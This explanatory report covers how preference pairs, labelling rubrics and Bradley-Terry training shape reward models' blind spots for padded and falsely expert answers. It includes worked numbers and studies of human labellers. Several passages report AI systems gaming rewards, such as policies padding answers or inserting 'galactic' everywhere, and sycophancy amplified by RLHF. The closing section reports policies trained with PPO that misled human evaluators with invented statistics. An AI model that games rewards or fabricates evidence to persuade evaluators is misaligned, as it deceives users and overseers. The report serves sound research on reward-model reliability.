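# Reward-model data quality: how rejected answers and labelling rubrics affect the detection of filler and fake expertise

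## How a reward model learns from chosen and rejected answers

A reward model is a language model adapted to output a number instead of text. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to predict which answers people would prefer. Developers need it because training by trial and error requires far more graded answers than people could supply. They collect a limited number of human comparisons, fit the reward model to them, and use its scores to guide the rest of the training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It took its familiar form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors.

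Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, developers now mostly use that check as the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes such verifiable rewards as the current standard. Reward models fitted to preferences are still useful for open-ended work such as explanation, counselling or fiction, where no program can mark the answer and nobody can fully write down what makes it good. This is also the work in which an answer can most easily look good without being good. A reward model may therefore have a blind spot, meaning a kind of bad answer that it regularly scores as high as a good one, or higher. Whether it has one depends a lot on the comparisons used to train it.

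### One question, four answers

Take an invented prompt: why does salt melt ice on a road? A language model might produce any of these.

| Kind of answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain and correct | Salt dissolves in the thin film of water on the ice. Salty water freezes at a lower temperature than pure water, so the ice melts even when the road is somewhat below 0 °C. In severe cold it stops working. |
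| Expert and correct | Dissolved sodium and chloride ions lower the chemical potential of liquid water but not that of ice, so the melting point falls: in dilute solution by about 1.86 °C per mole of ions per kilogram of water, with a limit near −21 °C. |
| Padded | Great question! Many people wonder about this every winter. Salt has long played an important role in road safety, and there are several factors to consider. Broadly speaking, it interacts with the ice in ways that help it to melt, although results can vary. |
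| Falsely expert | Salt triggers an exothermic halide cascade that destabilises the hexagonal lattice and heats the ice past its crystallisation threshold, a mechanism conclusively established in the cryochemical literature. |

The padded answer is almost all filler, which is text that lengthens or decorates an answer without adding information the reader needs. Vague statements such as "several factors to consider" are also filler because they would fit nearly any question. A fake-expert answer signals expertise through jargon, confidence or citations that its content does not support. The one here gets the chemistry wrong (dissolving table salt absorbs a little heat rather than releasing it) and appeals to literature without giving an author, title or date.

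*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) describes counterparts to both filler and fake expertise, listing length, jargon and vagueness among the features that reward models may overvalue. According to the paper, jargon can give "a superficial impression of expertise" without making an answer more useful, and vague statements may escape criticism because they are hard to falsify. In its example of jargon, a sentence about exercise refers to "hemodynamic homeostasis" where the plain version mentions healthy blood pressure. The main problem with that sentence is that it is needlessly hard to read, not that it is false. Jargon can be a sign of fake expertise, but whether the expertise is fake depends on whether real knowledge supports the answer.

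Long or technical answers can be good. The expert answer above is full of technical terms, but a chemistry student would rightly pick it over the plain one because it gives the size of the effect and the reason for it. A road engineer might want an answer three times as long that compares different salts. A reward model that simply marked down length and terminology would make a different error by scoring these useful answers too low.

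### From two answers to a label

Suppose the developer samples the plain answer and the padded one and asks a labeller to decide which is better under a labelling rubric, the written instructions and criteria for the comparison. This produces a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that the label may also come from another language model or from upvotes on a web forum.

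*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons from the chip company Nvidia, has a well-documented rubric. Two different models answered each prompt, and three to five annotators each marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better, or declared neither valid. The researchers kept the three verdicts that agreed most, discarded samples where even those three differed widely, and averaged the three verdicts for each remaining sample. They excluded exact ties from reward-model training.

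Their annotators rated each answer on five scales before ranking the pair. Overall helpfulness mattered most in the ranking, followed by correctness and completeness, then clarity. Verbosity and complexity of language came last, and in most cases were to have "no direct impact" on the ranking, because good answers can be short or long. Annotators were told to penalise irrelevant detail under clarity and missing information under completeness. A highly technical answer lost marks for clarity if a much more accessible one was possible, while a childishly simple answer to a request for PhD-level detail could lose marks for completeness. Length could decide the ranking only when two answers tied on everything else, in which case the shorter one won. Even with such careful instructions, 31% of the annotators' short justifications contained a word to do with length or detail. Some of those words,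 such as "comprehensive" or "thorough", may well have referred to substance rather than length, and a keyword count cannot tell which was meant.

Ouyang and colleagues had labellers prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness when labelling the training data, then reversed the order for the final evaluation. The rubric behind their reward model therefore differed from the one used to grade the finished product. This difference matters for fake-expert answers, which can seem very helpful until somebody checks them.

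### From labels to scores

To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, read off at the end of the answer. Write that number as r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. Training rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

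Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, calls the model a useful approximation and not a law of nature. Training then maximises the probability of the labels that people actually gave, which comes to the same thing as minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

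Suppose the plain answer was chosen over the padded one, and the reward model scores them 2.0 and 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives the label a predicted probability of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20. If the scores were equal, the probability would be one half and the loss would be log 2, about 0.69. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.70. Each training step changes the model's weights to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The change gets smaller as the gap grows, so the model learns very little from a pair it already separates by a wide margin.

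The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so the probability and the loss would be the same if the answers had scored 102.0 and 100.5. *OR Else* (2026) therefore calls the zero of the learned scale "not identified", and Ouyang and colleagues had to set one by hand, shifting all scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would also leave the loss unchanged, because both answers in a pair share a prompt and training never compares an answer about road salt with an answer about anything else. A reward model therefore learns that one answer was preferred to another answer to the same prompt, not that either answer is good.

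The label also leaves out the reason for the choice. If the plain answer beat the padded one, the model has to learn from many other pairs whether it was chosen for its content, its brevity or its lack of an exclamation mark. Training usually ignores the strength of the preference too. According to Lambert, Meta trained Llama 2 with a version of the loss that required a wider score gap when one answer was strongly preferred, but removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

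A reward model can have good overall accuracy and still fail completely on a kind of answer that rarely appears in the pairs used to measure it. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72% of the time, about as often as two labellers agreed with each other. That is respectable for noisy judgements, but an average over ordinary pairs doesn't show how the models did on rare kinds of answer.

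### From scores to a trained policy

Now the reward model goes to work. The language model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes fresh answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( policy ‖ starting point )

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the answers that the policy writes. The second is a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved from a frozen copy of its starting version. It is the log of how many times more likely an answer has become since the start, averaged over the answers that the policy now gives. The number β sets the penalty per nat. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality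 stalls or falls.

A modest error in the reward model's scores can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores the padded answer 1.6 and the plain one 1.2. Under the objective's exact solution, which Ivison and colleagues use in their account of a related method, the odds of the padded answer against the plain one grow by a factor of e^(0.4/β). Lambert's *Lecture 4* gives 0.01 to 0.1 as a typical range for β. At 0.1 the factor is about 55, and at 0.05 it is about 3,000. Real training stops well before the exact solution, so these factors are limits rather than forecasts. Because the penalty depends only on distance, it holds the policy back from good and bad answers equally.

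Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which raises the probability of outputs that earned more reward than expected, lowers the probability of those that earned less, and clips each update to limit how much the policy changes at once. Many training runs in 2025 and 2026 use a related algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need the extra model that PPO trains to estimate the expected reward. The KL penalty has become less common, and Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many training runs for reasoning omit it.

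PPO and GRPO both optimise whatever the reward contains, so the choice between them has a limited effect on filler and fake expertise. Suppose a GRPO group consists of the four road-salt answers, scored 1.2 (plain), 1.4 (expert), 1.6 (padded) and 0.6 (falsely expert). Because the average is 1.2, training gives the plain answer no push, the expert answer a small push up, and the padded answer a push twice as large. PPO would also favour padding if it used the same scores. When Baldo and colleagues trained a story-writing policy with GRPO-style updates on the score of a preference reward model alone, almost all of its stories ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

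Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same Bradley-Terry form, so the pairs matter just as much.

### Two meanings of "rubric"

So far in this report, "rubric" has meant the instructions given to whoever labels the pairs. Since about 2025 the word has often meant a checklist that produces the reward directly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how rubrics moved from evaluating models to training them. It distinguishes rubrics that score broad dimensions, like the one Nvidia's annotators used, from "atomic" rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no propositions. Checklists used for training are often atomic.

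*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard arrangement for rubric-based training. Each prompt has its own weighted criteria, with positive weights for things the answer should do and negative weights for things it should avoid. A judge, a language model prompted to compare or grade answers, decides whether each criterion holds. The reward is the combined weight of the desirable criteria met and the undesirable ones avoided, divided by the total weight. GRPO then trains the policy on this reward.

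For the road-salt question, a checklist might give 5 points for stating that dissolved salt lowers the freezing point, 3 for mentioning that salt fails in severe cold, and −4 for claiming that salt works by heating the ice. An answer earns the 4 points of the negative item by not making the false claim. The plain and expert answers both earn 12 out of 12, or 1.0, and the falsely expert answer earns 0. The padded answer earns 4 out of 12 only because it says too little to include the false claim.

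A labelling rubric affects the policy indirectly, through the people or models who follow it and then through a reward model that has to infer what they had in mind. A checklist reward removes the need for that inference. The two methods can also be combined, since developers may use checklist scores to decide which of two answers becomes the chosen one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) includes this possibility in its general definition. However, explicit criteria do not settle what counts as quality, and Mahmoud and colleagues stress that checklist rewards remain proxies. In the road-salt example, the plain answer still scores 1.0 after three paragraphs of filler are added, because none of the checklist's criteria concerns padding.

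## Why comparisons leave blind spots, worked through in numbers

A reward model with only two weights is small enough to solve by hand, and even one that small shows how sensible comparisons can produce a blind spot. The model below is an illustration and does not describe any real system. Suppose an answer has just two features, correct substance (c) and an expert tone (e), each either present (1) or absent (0). The reward is

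r = w_c · c + w_e · e

and training has to find the weights w_c and w_e. The four road-salt answers cover every combination.

| Answer | c | e | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 1 | 0 | w_c |
| Expert and correct | 1 | 1 | w_c + w_e |
| Padded | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falsely expert | 0 | 1 | w_e |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores equals the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of labels favouring one answer to labels favouring the other. If 80% of labels favour the better answer, the gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. With unlimited data, training the toy model means solving simultaneous equations, one for each kind of pair.

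### When substance and tone always come together

Suppose every pair sets the expert, correct answer against the padded one. Call this a bundled pair, because the chosen answer has both features and the rejected answer has neither. If labellers pick the better answer 80% of the time, the data supply a single equation:

w_c + w_e = 1.39

Any split of the 1.39 between substance and tone fits the bundled pairs equally well. If the weights are 1.39 for substance and 0 for tone, the falsely expert answer scores no better than padding. If they are 0 and 1.39, the falsely expert answer ties with the best answer, and the plain, correct one ties with padding. Both solutions have the same loss and the same accuracy on any number of new bundled pairs, so a test set collected in the same way cannot show which one the model has learned.

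If both weights start at zero, training raises them by equal amounts, because the two features differ in the same way in every pair. Both weights end at 0.69, and the answer with fake expertise ties with the plain, correct one. Adding more bundled pairs would give a more precise estimate of the sum of the weights, but the two answers would still tie.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove more generally in *RRM* that when a surface feature correlates perfectly with real quality, the labels cannot show whether that feature influences the choice at all. They also point out that if 80% of winning answers are longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models read.

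Perfect correlation is rare in practice, but strong correlation also does damage. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) used UltraFeedback, a public dataset with separate ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated labels by giving truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following the rest, then built training sets in which the correlation between the two ratings ranged from 0 to 0.9. On fresh pairs like the training pairs, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where one answer rated higher on truthfulness and the other on instruction-following, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63. Both features are real qualities, so the experiment does not measure fake expertise, but the statistical problem is the same.

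An earlier study of simulated robots shows that a learned reward can do well on test comparisons and still favour the wrong behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted a reward to 52,326 comparisons of a robot feeding a person with a spoon. In most of the examples the spoon approached from the front, so the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position shrank together. The learned reward predicted unseen comparisons with 97.6% accuracy, but it relied on the signed difference and gave a higher score to moving the spoon behind the person's head than to feeding them.

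### Adding pairs that pull them apart

The obvious repair is to add pairs in which the plain, correct answer faces the falsely expert one. In these split pairs each answer has one feature, so the score gap is w_c − w_e. Write A for the log-odds of the better answer winning a bundled pair and B for the log-odds of the plain, correct answer winning a split pair. Then

w_c + w_e = A and w_c − w_e = B

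Adding the two equations gives w_c = (A + B)/2, and subtracting them gives w_e = (A − B)/2. In the table below, labellers always get 80% of bundled pairs right, so A and the score of the expert, correct answer are both always 1.39. Only the labellers' accuracy on the split pairs changes.

| Plain, correct answer wins the split pair | B | w_c (score of the plain, correct answer) | w_e (score of the falsely expert answer) |
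|---|---|---|---|
| No split pairs, weights start at zero | – | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 40% of the time | −0.41 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 95% of the time | 2.94 | 2.17 | −0.78 |

At 80%, the repair works perfectly. Tone adds nothing to the score, both correct answers score 1.39, and the falsely expert answer drops to the same score as padding.

When only 40% of labellers prefer the plain answer, because most are taken in by jargon and confidence, the new data make the reward model worse, even though the developer paid for the right comparisons. The plain answer's score minus the falsely expert one's is now log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41, where the two used to tie. Collecting more labels from the same people would only fix the weight on tone more firmly at 0.90.

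Even when most labels are correct, the reward model may still favour an expert tone. If labellers pick the plain answer 60% of the time, w_c is 0.90 and w_e is 0.49. The plain answer scores higher, but an expert tone still adds 0.49 to the score of any answer, right or wrong. Which row of the table is realistic depends on how often labellers recognise false expertise, which studies of people have measured.

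*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a similar result for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, with agreement in place of expert tone. It shows that a single measure of labellers' bias determines whether the learned reward favours agreement over correctness.

### When the correction goes too far

The labellers do best in the 95% row, yet the reward model now penalises real expertise. It scores the correct expert answer at 1.39 and the equally correct plain answer at 2.17. The toy model therefore predicts that people would choose the plain answer 69% of the time, although no labeller compared the two.

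Labellers got 95% of the split pairs right but only 80% of the bundled pairs, and a reward with two weights can fit that difference only by penalising expert tone. The labellers may not dislike expert tone itself, and perhaps just find false expertise worse than padding. Scores of 1.39 for each correct answer, 0 for the padded one and −1.56 for the falsely expert one would fit all the labels exactly. Those scores need a third weight, for the combination of tone and substance, and two kinds of pair cannot determine three weights. A more flexible reward model could represent what the labellers meant, but training on these data would not guarantee that it did.

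The penalty gets worse if the developer trains only on split pairs. Expert tone then appears only in rejected answers, and the data determine only the difference w_c − w_e, not each weight separately. With 80% correct labels and both weights starting at zero, w_c ends at 0.69 and w_e at −0.69, so the expert, correct answer scores 0, the same as padding.

The chosen answers therefore also need to include good ones that sound expert, preferably paired with answers that make the comparison informative. If both answers in a pair sound expert and only one is right, the score gap is w_c alone. The gap is w_e alone when both are right and only one sounds expert. Suppose the developer in the 95% case adds pairs of the two correct answers, in the same number as each other kind of pair, and labellers split evenly on them. The resulting three equations in two unknowns have no exact solution, but the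 best fit moves to w_c = 1.99 and w_e = −0.33, which cuts the penalty on expert tone by more than half.

Two methods from Google DeepMind build this kind of balance into the data. Liu and colleagues add answers to other prompts as rejected answers, so a polished text with all the usual surface features loses because it answers a different question. In the toy model, such a text has e = 1 and c = 0, and its label is almost certainly right. They also pair two off-topic answers and label them a tie. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses similar ties to teach the reward model to ignore surface features. It also uses pairs in which a language model has improved or damaged one real quality, such as factual accuracy. An off-topic answer is much easier to recognise than a convincing falsehood about road salt, so I expect the damaged answers to matter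 more for detecting fake expertise.

Over-correction also happens in real reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school mathematics questions, each with three answers: a correct one of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. An older model favoured the long correct answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) found that the strength of such a correction can determine whether a policy's answers get longer or shorter during training, and that neither change means that more answers are correct.

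Zero isn't always the right weight for tone either. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people preferred the version with more jargon in about 21% of pairs, so a reward model that never scored that version higher would also mispredict readers' preferences.

### Random noise and systematic error

Labels can be wrong in large numbers without creating a preference for false expertise. Suppose labellers would get 80% of both kinds of pair right, but a faulty interface flips 30% of all labels at random. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the standard formula for this. If p is the original share of correct labels and ε the flip rate, the share after flipping is

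(1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

which here is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.49 for both kinds of pair, so w_c is 0.49 and w_e is still 0. The fooled labellers in the 40% case also produced a w_c of 0.49, but with a w_e of 0.90. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, their errors amount to a net change in only 20% of all labels. Those errors are fewer than the random flips but do more harm, because they all favour the falsely expert answer.

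Random flips move every share towards one half but never past it, as long as ε is below one half, so in the toy model they cannot change the sign of either weight. Systematic error, however, reverses the ranking once more than half of the labels on split pairs favour the falsely expert answer.

Experiments with real reward models mostly show the same pattern. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets, and the reward models they trained kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy. The models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 instead of reversing.

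Even when the loss is corrected for a known rate ε of random label flips, the error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). At a 30% flip rate, that factor is 2.5. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, a developer would need about six times as many pairs to reach the same bound as with no flips.

Label noise can also lead a reward model to score longer answers higher, which the toy model does not predict. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped labels at random and found that the average score gap halved once a sixth of the labels were wrong for a small reward model, or a third for a larger one. Swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so the usual accuracy test would barely detect the damage. Swapping half the labels left them with no information and raised the correlation between score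 and length from 0.16 to 0.39. In that case the toy model would score every answer zero, but a real network's scores still vary, and here they tended to be higher for longer answers.

Which labels are wrong also matters. When Wu swapped 30% of labels, 40% of the smaller model's preferences flipped if the swaps were on the pairs with the smallest score gaps, compared with 23% if they were on the pairs with the largest gaps. A pair that sets a plain answer against a convincing fake is likely to have a small score gap.

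More labellers help only if their errors differ. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could push many labellers the same way. In their example, a fifth of the labels come from people whose choices have shifted by 15 percentage points, which moves an even split to 53% however many labels the developer collects. This is a hypothesis, and the numbers are illustrative. A shared error is harmless if it is unrelated to the features of the answers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a uniform shift in the rating scale barely affected accuracy.

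### What two features leave out

Real answers have far more than two features, and the value of each depends on the reader. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask specialised questions and prefer answers full of jargon. A reward model that isn't given information about who asked may learn that jargon is good for everybody. The toy model likewise uses one w_e for both the chemistry student and the driver.

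A real reward model also computes substance and tone from shared internal representations, so training that changes its response to one can change its response to the other. Its reliance on surface features shifts during training too. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave less weight to pairs on which a reward model's preference depended heavily on surface features. On a hard test where these features mislead, ordinary training scored 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. Weights computed once before training lowered the score to 38.5%, while weights recomputed throughout training raised it to 50.0%.

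Finally, the equations assume unlimited data. With only ten split pairs and labellers who are right 80% of the time, there is about a one in eight chance that six or fewer labels are correct. Even six correct labels would give tone a weight of 0.49 by chance. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes this problem using a quantity called connectivity. For a linear reward like the toy model's, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which here measures how much the pairs vary in the direction they test least. It is zero if all the pairs are bundled, 0.1 if 5% are split and 1 if half are split. The paper's error bound is inversely proportional to connectivity, so it is ten times larger with 5% split pairs than with half.

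In their simulations, rejected answers that were much too easy or much too hard lowered connectivity, and low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy. They also warn against assuming that the Bradley-Terry model fits when someone has made the chosen answer by editing the rejected one. The model is sure to fit when the two answers are generated independently, but the answers in an edited pair are not. Yet editing is also the most direct way to make a pair that differs in substance but not in tone.

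## What human labellers reward: studies of people

In the toy model, adding the right comparisons helped only if enough labellers preferred a plain, correct answer to a falsely expert one. It worked when 80% of them did, but backfired when only 40% did. Few studies measure that share directly, but several have given people confident or padded answers containing errors and recorded which ones they approved. These studies can establish what people reward, but not what a reward model learns, because a network fitted to thousands of labels may average out some of the labellers' mistakes and add others. The models that Wu trained on scrambled labels, for example, developed a preference for length.

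### Confidence hides factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran an early controlled test. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added a hidden instruction to change the style. One instruction asked for an answer written "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if by somebody who knew the topic well. The others asked for a cautious and uncertain tone, long words and technical terms, or language fit for a child. Together with a baseline that had no style instruction, this gave 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. The researchers then carefully checked 300 answers to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers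 in which the crowdworkers found an error and the share in which the researchers did, leaving out answers that refused the request.

| Style | Factual error, crowd | Factual error, careful check | Repetition, crowd | Repetition, careful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
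| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 3.2% | 15.2% |

In the baseline, crowdworkers flagged about a fifth as many answers for factual errors as the careful check did. The ratio was more than half for cautious answers and less than a tenth for assertive ones. The instructions asked crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid 60 pence a pair and median pay was over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes to check two answers for seven kinds of error.

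In this experiment, a confident tone helped false claims to pass, whereas technical language made the crowd more likely to miss repetition, the nearest thing to filler in the study. The crowd found about as many factual errors in complex answers as in the baseline, and the complex answers actually contained slightly fewer.

The careful check covered only about 60 answers per style, so each of its rates is based on fifteen errors or fewer. That is enough to show that crowdworkers miss most factual errors, but it is weak evidence that they miss more when the tone is assertive. The shortfall was 22 points for assertive answers and 16 for ordinary ones. There is stronger evidence for the difference between assertive and cautious answers. The researchers also admit that they were not strictly unbiased checkers.

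In an earlier part of the same study, crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 answers, and a separate group rated the same answers by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall score the most. Factual errors, and details that contradicted the request, lowered it much less. The crowdworkers who marked these errors had noticed them, yet the errors made little difference to the other group's ratings. The ratings don't show whether that group overlooked the errors or didn't mind them.

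Annotators also could not judge each criterion separately. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a completely different prompt. Annotators correctly rated it irrelevant, but they also rated it less factual, although the mismatch did not make its claims any less true. The same spillover could help a confident answer, since labellers who form a good first impression of it may also rate its facts more highly. In these data, overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Some of this may be because an answer's quality makes it seem more assertive.

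### Experts and lay people on the same wrong answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, come closest to measuring the share that the toy model needs, though for length rather than expert tone. They had GPT-4 answer 40 everyday questions in twelve ways, varying the length (about 50 or 100 words), the grammar and the number of factual errors. A team of 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs, and 20 better-educated annotators, whom the paper calls experts, judged a sample of 200 pairs. The results are Elo ratings. Elo has the same mathematical form as the Bradley-Terry model, so a gap between two ratings converts to an expected share of wins, with a tie counting as half.

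| Comparison | Crowd prefers the correct answer | Experts prefer the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and long against major errors and long | 59% | 83% |
| Correct and short against major errors and long | 42% | 69% |

When the answers were equally long, the crowd's 59% was close to the toy model's 60% case, where an irrelevant feature still earns a bonus. When the wrong answer was longer, the crowd's 42% was close to the case where new comparisons make the reward model worse. The errors were obvious. One wrong answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. A labeller who accepts that answer has probably not read it, and a plausible falsehood about road salt would be harder to catch.

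The experts in this study held a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country but were not specialists. The questions needed no special knowledge, so the experts' advantage probably came from reading more carefully. Their ratings are imprecise because some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons. Agreement between the experts and the crowd was 0.08, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

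In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3 answer questions from a website where doctors answer the public. Four physicians graded GPT-3's answers for accuracy. About 100 lay participants, who didn't know who had written each answer, then judged 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 81% of the doctors' answers and 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers. Length doesn't explain this, because the three kinds of answer had similar word counts. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

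The result is weaker than the titles suggest, because "low accuracy" was defined loosely. An answer counted as low accuracy if three physicians said it was maybe accurate and the fourth said yes. These physicians also knew that a machine had written the answers. Six others who graded without knowing this found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Some of the "low accuracy" answers that lay people accepted may therefore have been good enough to accept.

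A more recent survey found more favourable evidence of lay people's judgement. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people fifteen chatbot replies about complaints such as chest pain and heartburn. Between 62% and 87% of participants judged each correct reply accurate, and between 11% and 36% judged each wrong reply accurate. Participants trusted accurate replies two points more on a seven-point scale, and tone made little difference. However, the survey barely tested tone, because participants tended to find the chatbot confident even when its wording was tentative, so it is weak evidence against the assertiveness result. The researchers also decided which replies were accurate without asking a clinician, and they did not vary accuracy and tone independently.

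Evaluators with more training don't always find more errors. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's advice about medicines. Evaluators at three levels of training found factual errors in 46% (beginner), 33% (advanced) and 56% (expert) of ChatGPT's answers, yet all three groups preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time. They agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better but poorly on which answers contained errors. Labellers of a preference dataset can therefore agree on nearly every choice without having found the same faults.

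Experts and crowdworkers give different reasons for preferring one answer over another. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) compares 50 written justifications from each group. Experts mentioned completeness twice as often as crowdworkers and gave more weight to factual accuracy. Crowdworkers more often cited conciseness and specific detail, which are easier to judge without knowing the subject. Labellers with these preferences should mark down vague filler, but they may also reward invented statistics, because those are specific. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators were more satisfied with answers that had more depth and more references, even when the answers' credibility was doubtful.

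Crowdworkers and experts also disagree on matters other than facts. On summaries, *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) reports agreement between the two groups of 0.02 on coherence and −0.35 on consistency with the source, where a negative figure is worse than chance. On empathic replies, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a median agreement of 0.33. These figures don't measure whether crowdworkers favour fake expertise, but they suggest that developers who hire crowdworkers get labels that reflect a different standard from the experts' and are also noisier.

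### When a policy has learned to persuade

The models in the studies so far had not been trained to satisfy the people judging their answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained policies with PPO and then measured how well people could check the policies' output. In the reading task, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide and could consult the passage, which at about 5,000 tokens was much too long to read in that time. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

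For reading, the researchers used two reward models. One was fitted to human judgements of the same kind of argument, and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. For programming, the reward was based on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students worked.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after PPO | Wrong outputs approved, before and after PPO |
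|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators became less accurate than chance. Their effort had not declined, since they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's code.

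The trained policies' methods look a lot like fake expertise. In one example, the policy supported a wrong choice with a made-up passage of economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right. The untrained policy also invented evidence, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and evaluators found it less convincing. In programming, the trained policy wrote denser code with fewer helper functions, so the students relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs could pass.

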